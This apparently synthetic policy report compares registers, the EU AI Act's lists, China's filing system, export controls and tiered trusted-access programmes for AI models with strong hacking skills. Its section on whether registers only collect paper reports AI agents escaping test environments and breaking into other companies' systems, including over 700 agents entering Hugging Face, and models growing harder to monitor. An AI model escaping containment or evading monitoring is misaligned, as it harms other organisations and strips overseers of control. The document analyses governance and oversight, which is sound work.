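# Conditional listing and tiered restrictions for dual-use AI systems

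## What conditional lists, tiers, licences and export controls are

Under conditional listing, an authority puts something on an official list because it meets stated conditions, and legal consequences apply for as long as it meets them. Governments keep lists of roughly this kind for chemicals, medical devices and equipment with military uses, and since 2023 they have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some models can find flaws in software, which can help a company repair its own code or help a criminal break into it. Regulators therefore have to decide who may have such models and on what terms.

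Rules cannot easily allow defensive AI skills while forbidding offensive ones, because the two overlap heavily. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, pairs the two kinds of skill in a table that shows this overlap. Automated penetration testing, in which a program attacks a network to find its weaknesses, can help defenders fix those weaknesses or attackers exploit them. Writing malicious software and writing security tools require much the same ability to design and automate programs. Most rules therefore apply to the model as a whole, its maker, its users, or the country it is going to, rather than to the skill itself.

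### The basic terms

In EU law, dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, takes nearly the same definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Other rules use the term more broadly, such as US policy on pathogen research, which applies it to work that might affect public health, crops or the environment. The broader sense suits hacking better, since a gang that locks up a hospital's computers has no military purpose. This report therefore uses "dual-use" to mean useful for both civilian and military purposes, or for both defence and attack. Whether the term covers advanced AI in international law is unsettled. Around 2024, the Centre for Future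 Generations found no multilateral agreement on the question. A US order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, referred to dual-use models, while the EU's AI Act did not use the term for models.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer keeps them private, the weights are closed, and customers send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. They often do this through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program communicates with another. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, log requests or cut someone off.

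Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot control who uses them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that publication cannot be undone, because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. Any scheme that limits who may use a model therefore depends on someone keeping control of the weights. Older export rules have a related gap. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU regulation exclude software that is generally available to the public. It is unclear how they would treat a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

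Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A threshold is the value above which a rule applies, and several AI rules set theirs in training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the method as simple but imprecise. Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, judged that tests of dangerous abilities were not yet good enough to decide which models a rule should cover, so they used compute, the quantity of training data and the size of the model as proxies.

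A threshold based on training compute must define which operations count. California's law on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, counts later fine-tuning and other material changes along with the original training run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 2 × 10^25 on refining the model, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses a threshold of 10^26, though neither stage would have crossed it alone. A short-lived US export rule of January 2025 also counted later training but excluded collecting and sorting data, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025).

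A threshold can also be a test result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, grades their hacking skill from 0 (none) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that a model's highest grade in any area should decide how its developer treats it, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5.

### The five parts of a listing scheme

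Any listing scheme has a trigger that brings a system in, conditions that the system or its maker must meet, a consequence of being listed, a review, and a way off the list. Most arguments about a particular scheme are about one of these parts. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose is a good example because they spell out nearly all five parts.

In their worked example, a model would enter the register if its training took at least 10^26 operations or drew on at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words), or if it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running. The threshold falls to 10^23 operations for a model that was trained mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that has demonstrably made work in that field easier for newcomers. Because these figures are public, a developer could work out whether its model qualifies.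 Export controls have normally worked this way too. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that US rules have for decades published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which they apply, while keeping the government's methods of assessment secret. The trigger itself can also be secret, as in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which applies the label "covered frontier model" to models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

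The proposed register would mostly require developers to provide information. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer would file the model's size, its training compute, the type and origin of its data, the security around it and the results of any tests. Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that a model is on the register, so an unregistered model would lose its customers. A developer that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a share of its turnover.

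Review can mean checking the entries or checking the rule itself. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They also expect the authority to keep changing the thresholds, because better algorithms produce more capable systems with the same compute. California law requires the second kind of review. Its Department of Technology must look at the definitions every year and may recommend changes, the National Law Review reports. The EU's AI Act permits updates to its threshold but has no automatic formula for them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

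A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. In February 2025, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates that by April two public models were above that level and about 30 were above 10^25. It extrapolates to a median of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. A rule meant for a handful of systems could apply to dozens within four years.

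Removing an item from a control list gets less attention than adding one. The European Commission can amend the EU's list of dual-use items by a simplified procedure, and an item removed from the list no longer needs permission on that ground. The reason for a listing can also lapse. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that once freely available models match a restricted one, its developer may do better to promote it among defenders than to keep restricting it, since attackers have the ability anyway. A scheme with no way to remove models would keep restricting older ones while stronger ones circulate. Removal can also be too easy, if a developer can shed the label by making a trivial change to the model and renaming it.

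### Four instruments that people confuse

A register is a public or closed list of systems or developers, with certain required information about each. Entry does not require an official's approval. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a model register include neither licensing nor mandatory standards, though they say it could later support them.

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting, for example before training a model, releasing it or sending it abroad. McKernon and colleagues distinguish licences from mandatory standards, which specify how something must be done and may be enforced only after the product is on sale. Licensing controls who may do it at all, and the authority can revoke a licence, as it can a doctor's. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government early access to some models, but the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced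 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this stops short of licensing because developers take part voluntarily.

An export control governs who abroad may receive something. The usual way to control an export is to require a licence for it, so the two are easy to confuse. But a country could require a licence to release models at home while letting the weights leave freely, or control the export of weights without licensing release at home. Exports also include electronic transfers, and under the EU regulation anyone who transmits an item this way may be an exporter.

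US law also counts some transfers within the country as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, explains in *What is a deemed export?* that sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States is an export. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, guidance for the university's staff, compares how the two main sets of rules determine the destination country. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The rules for military items use every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Sharing controlled technology with an engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship and became Canadian therefore counts as an export to Canada under the dual-use rules, and to both Canada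 and Iran under the military rules.

A tier is a level of restriction, and conditional lists, licences and export controls can all have tiers. The EU sets export permissions by destination. A general authorisation covers certain exports to countries such as Japan, Canada and the United States, but a company exporting elsewhere may need an individual authorisation for a single recipient. California puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers set tiers by what the model can do and who is asking. Its three tiers are promoting access to low-risk abilities, managed access for chosen defenders, and denial by default, under which only a select few get access.

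Laws often combine these instruments. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year and to obtain special authorisation for substances of high concern. It also allows EU-wide restrictions on the most dangerous substances.

The combinations matter because a trigger does not determine which restriction follows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set thresholds, and the same figure leads to a ban in one and to licensing or monitoring in two others. Laws differ in a similar way. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that California adopted the 10^26 figure from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had by then rescinded. The January 2025 export rule also used that figure, but only for closed weights, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial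 Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| Training compute above | Rule or proposal | What follows | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| 10^25 | Agreements proposed by Miotti and by Aguirre | Licensing or monitoring | *How to Catch a GPU* |
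| 10^25 | Agreement proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | *How to Catch a GPU* |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Reports to the US government | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* |
| 10^26 | California's frontier model law | Published transparency report | National Law Review |
| 10^26 | US export rule of January 2025 | Export control on closed weights | Perkins Coie |

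### Model X and the rival approaches

A hypothetical system, Model X, makes the regimes easier to compare. It belongs to a US company that keeps the weights closed. Its training took 2 × 10^26 operations, and it can find and exploit flaws in software. The company has customers and staff of many nationalities.

Model X's compute is twice the California threshold and twenty times the European one. An outsider cannot work out whether it is a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, because the threshold is secret. The nationality of the staff matters as much as that of the customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the order in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Model X's compute is known exactly but its hacking ability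 only loosely, which is roughly a regulator's position before anyone has run good tests.

There are six competing approaches to systems like Model X. With a public register, the company would file information about Model X with an authority and take on the duties that come with registration. Under trusted access, the company would offer the model to vetted users, such as security teams, before releasing it to the public or instead of doing so. Under government approval before release, officials would examine the model and could block its release. Export controls would require permission before the model reached foreign countries or foreign persons. A fifth approach would regulate the companies that build models and the uses people make of them, without singling out Model X. Protective listing protects what is listed, such as cultural property in wartime or a civilian data centre where Model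 X might run, as long as those responsible keep to the conditions.

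## The case for registers: duties that follow from being listed

Supporters of registers argue that a state cannot govern AI systems it does not know about. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, observed that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose about their models, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors had. A government with so little information could not tell who had built something like Model X, who was using it, or whether a sale broke an export rule. Hadfield and her coauthors also thought it undemocratic for companies alone to hold this information, since their executives must serve shareholders.

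### A familiar tool

Registration is a common requirement with a long history. When a company registers, it names an agent who can accept legal papers, so that people with a claim against it know whom to sue. McKernon and colleagues give examples from riskier industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps registers of food plants, drug makers and medical devices, along with separate databases where doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm. Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the US government who has access to them and what security measures are in place. In 2024, the developers of the most advanced AI models had to report little or nothing comparable.

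Registration also requires less work from a developer than licensing does, since the developer mostly reports facts it already has. McKernon and colleagues would cut the work further by letting a developer group related models into a family and maintain entries only for the most capable ones. The government would know which models a later rule applied to, and its staff would learn about the technology by reading the filings. Hadfield and colleagues see registration as groundwork for licensing models in particular fields, such as those that help run a power grid.

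Registers in other industries are weak evidence that a register alone would control a dangerous product, because they work alongside inspection or approval. The FDA must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects manufacturers and enforces safety standards in addition to keeping its register, and officials inspect the pathogen laboratories and run background checks on key staff. Supporters present a register as a first step that a government needs in order to aim any later rules well, and do not really claim that it would be enough alone.

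### The EU's register of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act puts the idea into law in two places, registering AI systems by what people use them for and listing general-purpose models by how powerful they are.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit checks, the pricing of life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A tool for screening job applicants that a customer built on Model X would enter this register, but Model X itself would not enter it for being good at hacking.

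Some systems with a listed use can escape the high-risk label. Article 6(3) allows this where a system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it names four situations in which a provider can rely on that:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter.
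- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will read.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. Such a system always counts as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on classifying systems were still in draft in July 2026.

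The provider judges for itself whether its system is high-risk, and the register is a check on that judgement. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the text now in force, a provider must register even a system that it has judged not to be high-risk. A company that exempts itself therefore leaves a record that officials can question. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register these exempted systems, but legislators kept it and shortened the entry. They explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that the entries remain crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The provider must also write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them.

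Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register and record what they are using. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Those entries also omit the description of the data a system uses and how it works. The public therefore sees least about the systems the state uses to police people, which weakens the argument from democratic legitimacy where it seems strongest.

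Military systems do not appear in the register. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the exclusion for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act can still cover dual-use technology. If a company sells the same network scanner to an army and a bank, the bank's use stays within the Act. A version made only for the army falls outside it, even if a private contractor runs it, because the exclusion applies to any type of organisation.

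The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed most of the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or are such products themselves, have until 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover registration, which is in Section 5. But the duty to register depends on the classification rules in Section 1, so the database will probably have little to record before December 2027.

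Even then it will have gaps. According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities are treated more strictly. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 and left largely unchanged could stay outside the rules for years. The new dates are at least fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

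### The EU's list of powerful models

No single intended use describes a general-purpose model, because other companies build it into many products. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military aircraft. The EU AI Act therefore focuses on the model's abilities and possible impact. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

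Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Some of these basic duties do not apply to models under a genuinely free and open-source licence.

The Act places heavier duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though experts dispute how well that threshold identifies dangerous models. The open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

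The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that proves it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall well before training ends. If the Commission discovers a model that the developer failed to report, it can designate the model anyway.

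Along with its notification, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Act treats this as an exception, and the Commission must reject arguments that the developer has not substantiated well enough. According to the Commission's FAQ, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer it accepts the arguments, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. A developer therefore gains little by filing a weak rebuttal to buy time.

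A model below 10^25 operations can also end up on the list. The Commission may designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mondaq mentions factors that can raise the risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily users can remove its safeguards. The Act also specifically mentions the ability to find and exploit software flaws. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

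The Commission must publish the list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In early December 2026, it was unclear whether the Commission had done so. Without a published list, customers and researchers have no official way to check which models carry the extra duties, though the duties still apply.

Those duties have four parts. The developer must:

- test the model by standard methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
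- assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by convincing the Commission that other methods are adequate.

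These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the FAQ. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and require corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million.

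### China's filing system

China's filing system is older than the EU's and has a different trigger. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have applied to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A provider must file within ten working days of starting such a service, giving the name and type of service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it will make public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then issues a filing number, which the provider must show on its website or app. A provider that fails to file can receive a warning and, if it persists, a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and an order to stop updating its content.

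In August 2023, China extended filing to generative AI services with the same kind of public influence and also required a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. Providers should test the model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, and the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Models used only for research or inside a company are exempt, as long as the public in mainland China cannot use them.

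The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024. Apps that only call a model already on file can use a simpler local registration, which 105 had done by then. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI, which provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks.

Because officials review the assessment before a chatbot can launch publicly, the filing works much like a licence for these services. This complicates the claim that registers are light, because a form that a company only has to submit can become one that an official has to accept, without any change in its name. The Chinese trigger also does little about hacking. A company would not have to file for a model with strong offensive skills that it used only internally, but it would have to file for a harmless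 chatbot with a large audience.

### Two designs for a national register

Hadfield and colleagues, writing in 2023 for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposed a lighter arrangement than either of these. Developers of models slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data. McKernon and colleagues developed a fuller version a year later. The two proposals are not independent, since Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly collaborated on the second.

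| Scheme | Who files | What they file | When | Who can see it | Cost of not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Developers of models above roughly GPT-4's level | Size, training methods, data, known abilities | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Government, under a duty of confidentiality | Deploying or using the model is illegal |
| McKernon and colleagues | Developers above thresholds for compute, data or model size | The same kinds of facts, plus hardware, security, test results and monitoring | Before public release, then a check twice a year | Mainly government, with confidentiality where practical | Fine as a share of turnover, and customers may not use the model |
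| EU list of systemic-risk models | Developers above 10^25 operations | Proof of crossing the threshold, and documents on request | Within two weeks of crossing it or knowing they will | The Commission, and the public for the list itself | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Chinese filing of generative AI | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Algorithm details and a security assessment | Before public launch, in practice | The regulator, and the public for the names | No lawful launch, plus warnings and small fines |

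Both American proposals keep the filings confidential. Hadfield and colleagues did this to protect trade secrets, and they contrasted their plan with the public database in the EU's draft law at the time. A confidential register helps officials but does little for outside researchers, journalists or the customers of a risky model. A public one would help them too, but it would also show competitors how a developer trains its models and might help attackers choose which models to steal. The EU now combines a public list with private documentation.

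Both proposals also rely on customers to enforce the rules by refusing unregistered models. This costs the government much less than sending inspectors, but it works only on developers that want respectable customers. A criminal group running a copied model has no reason to check a register. Hadfield and colleagues expected this but argued that most developers would comply, leaving officials free to concentrate on the rest.

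Their plan is stricter than it first appears, though. It lists de-registration among the penalties for deceptive filings and makes it illegal to use an unregistered model, so the authority could shut down a model by removing it from the register. A developer would not need permission to begin, but could continue only while the authority kept the model registered. This is still milder than a licence, because the authority would have to find a fault before it acted, but how much milder depends on how narrowly the law defines the faults.

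### Do registers only collect paper?

Critics object that developers fill registers with forms about themselves that nobody checks. The EU's experience in 2026 partly supports this objection. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press. AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. In one case, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

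The companies had sent incident reports, as the Act requires. Virkkunen complained that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The second problem is harder for supporters of registers, because developers cannot report information they do not have, even on better forms.

A separate worry is whether developers report honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about compute and test results. As things stand, a developer could understate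 its training compute, and the Commission would need another source of information to notice.

Supporters can reply that the filing is only the first stage. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers. Some requests covered developers' security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish had made it easy to see which companies had not done so. The requests are legally binding, and companies risk a fine for giving false information. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself.

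In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The power to demand answers to such questions is a real improvement on 2023, when governments had to rely on what companies volunteered, but it is not the same as detecting the incidents.

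The EU's ability to check the answers depends on its staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, the EU announced another 38 staff to monitor AI companies (KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). In May, members of the European Parliament doubted that EU rules could cope with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and one asked whether the EU had the money (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). The AI Office is still working out its methods, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

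The objection therefore holds against a register without inspectors, but much less against one whose entries can lead to tests and fines. Inspectors who can test frontier models are expensive, so a register that depends on them is not as cheap as its supporters say. It may still cost less than licensing, because officials can choose which entries to examine instead of examining every model before release.

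### What an EU listing would require of Model X

The AI Act would cover Model X if the company offered it in the EU, even though the company is American and keeps the weights on its own servers. Offering access through an API counts as placing a model on the market. Model X's training run would cross the threshold for systemic risk when it was 5% complete. The company would know this in advance from its plans, so its two weeks to notify the Commission could start before training had properly begun.

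A rebuttal would probably fail. The company would have to show that Model X fell short of the most advanced models or posed no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission counts offensive hacking as a systemic risk, and Model X can find and exploit software flaws.

The company would then have to appoint a representative in the EU, keep technical documentation for the AI Office and publish a summary of its training data. It would also have to run adversarial tests, including on hacking, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. If its worldwide turnover were €2 billion, the maximum fine for a breach would be €60 million. A customer that modified Model X would become the provider of the modified version only if its training used more than a third of the original compute (about 7 × 10^25 operations), which few customers could afford. A customer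 that built a recruitment tool on Model X would have to register that tool separately once the high-risk rules apply.

Some of the duties could change who can use the model. Mondaq notes that guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests measures such as staged access, and that Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners. The company might therefore choose to limit Model X to security teams at first. If it sold the model to an army as well as to banks, the civilian sales would keep the model under the Act. But the company would not need the Commission's permission to release Model X, and the listing would not restrict the nationality of its customers or staff.

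## The case for trusted access: strong models for vetted users first

A register leaves the developer to decide who may use a registered model. One option is trusted access, in which vetted security teams get a strong model first, or get a version that refuses fewer requests. The main argument for it is that it gives defenders time. A flaw in a program endangers everyone who runs it until someone fixes it. If defenders can search for flaws with a strong model months before criminals have one, they can fix many flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

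### A head start for defenders

Anthropic made this argument when it started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. By June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

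If that estimate is right, both simple policies have serious drawbacks. A full release in April would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. A ban would have left the flaws in place for the next developer's model to find and denied defenders the best tool for finding them first. A graded release keeps much of the benefit, and the developer can widen it as its safeguards improve. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocked hacking work that could be used for good or harm, so customers who wanted the model for other work no longer had to wait because of its hacking skills.

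The head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws quickly. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who is slow to install it at risk. In tests on recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn new disclosures into working attacks in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

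### How two companies widened access

Glasswing's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in model usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The newcomers included Samsung and SK Telecom, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing to 150 Organizations in 15 Countries*, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

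OpenAI admitted more people sooner. In February 2026 it started *Trusted Access for Cyber*, with automated identity checks for individuals and $10 million in credits for teams that fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, it added higher tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, and gave the top tiers a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The model refuses fewer security requests than the standard one and can analyse a compiled program without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

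Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The two companies were sharing different models, so the numbers do not show that either was too strict or too lax. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and accepts applications from individuals.

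### How the tiers work

Applicants to Anthropic's programme must show who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the higher tiers, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires evidence of the work itself. A small penetration-testing firm, for example, can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or test report.

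| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Any customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | No vetting |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems, and building the tools for them | Up to 75 |
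| Specialized Access | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Up to 25 |

Applicants must also secure their own accounts, since anyone who takes over an approved account can use the same model as its owner. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Red Team Access also requires background checks and the use of devices that the organisation controls.

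Approval normally covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients, and the clients may then receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Some acts are banned in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and interference in elections. Anthropic records approved users' activity to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies.

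Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 simulated multi-step attacks, to test whether its safeguards enforce these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each attack five times at each access level, for 50 trials per level, as Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 trials, or 68%. With no safeguards, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

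The tiers give users very different tools, at least on this benchmark. The result also means that a Red Team user has nearly all of the model's offensive skill for most purposes, so safety at this tier depends on vetting and records.

Other defenders can benefit without using the model directly. Since August, some customers have been able to scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They cannot ask the model to write an attack, and a person must approve each patch. This is safer but less flexible than direct access, and it suits a company that wants its software repaired but has no security researchers.

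### What Glasswing's partners found and repaired

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

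Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic told reporters that the real number may be at least five times larger because the data came from a limited survey of partners (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the survey covered 33 organisations and that they had released more than 9,300 patches. That would be roughly 7% of the flaws, but the figure is imprecise because the organisations classified their findings differently.

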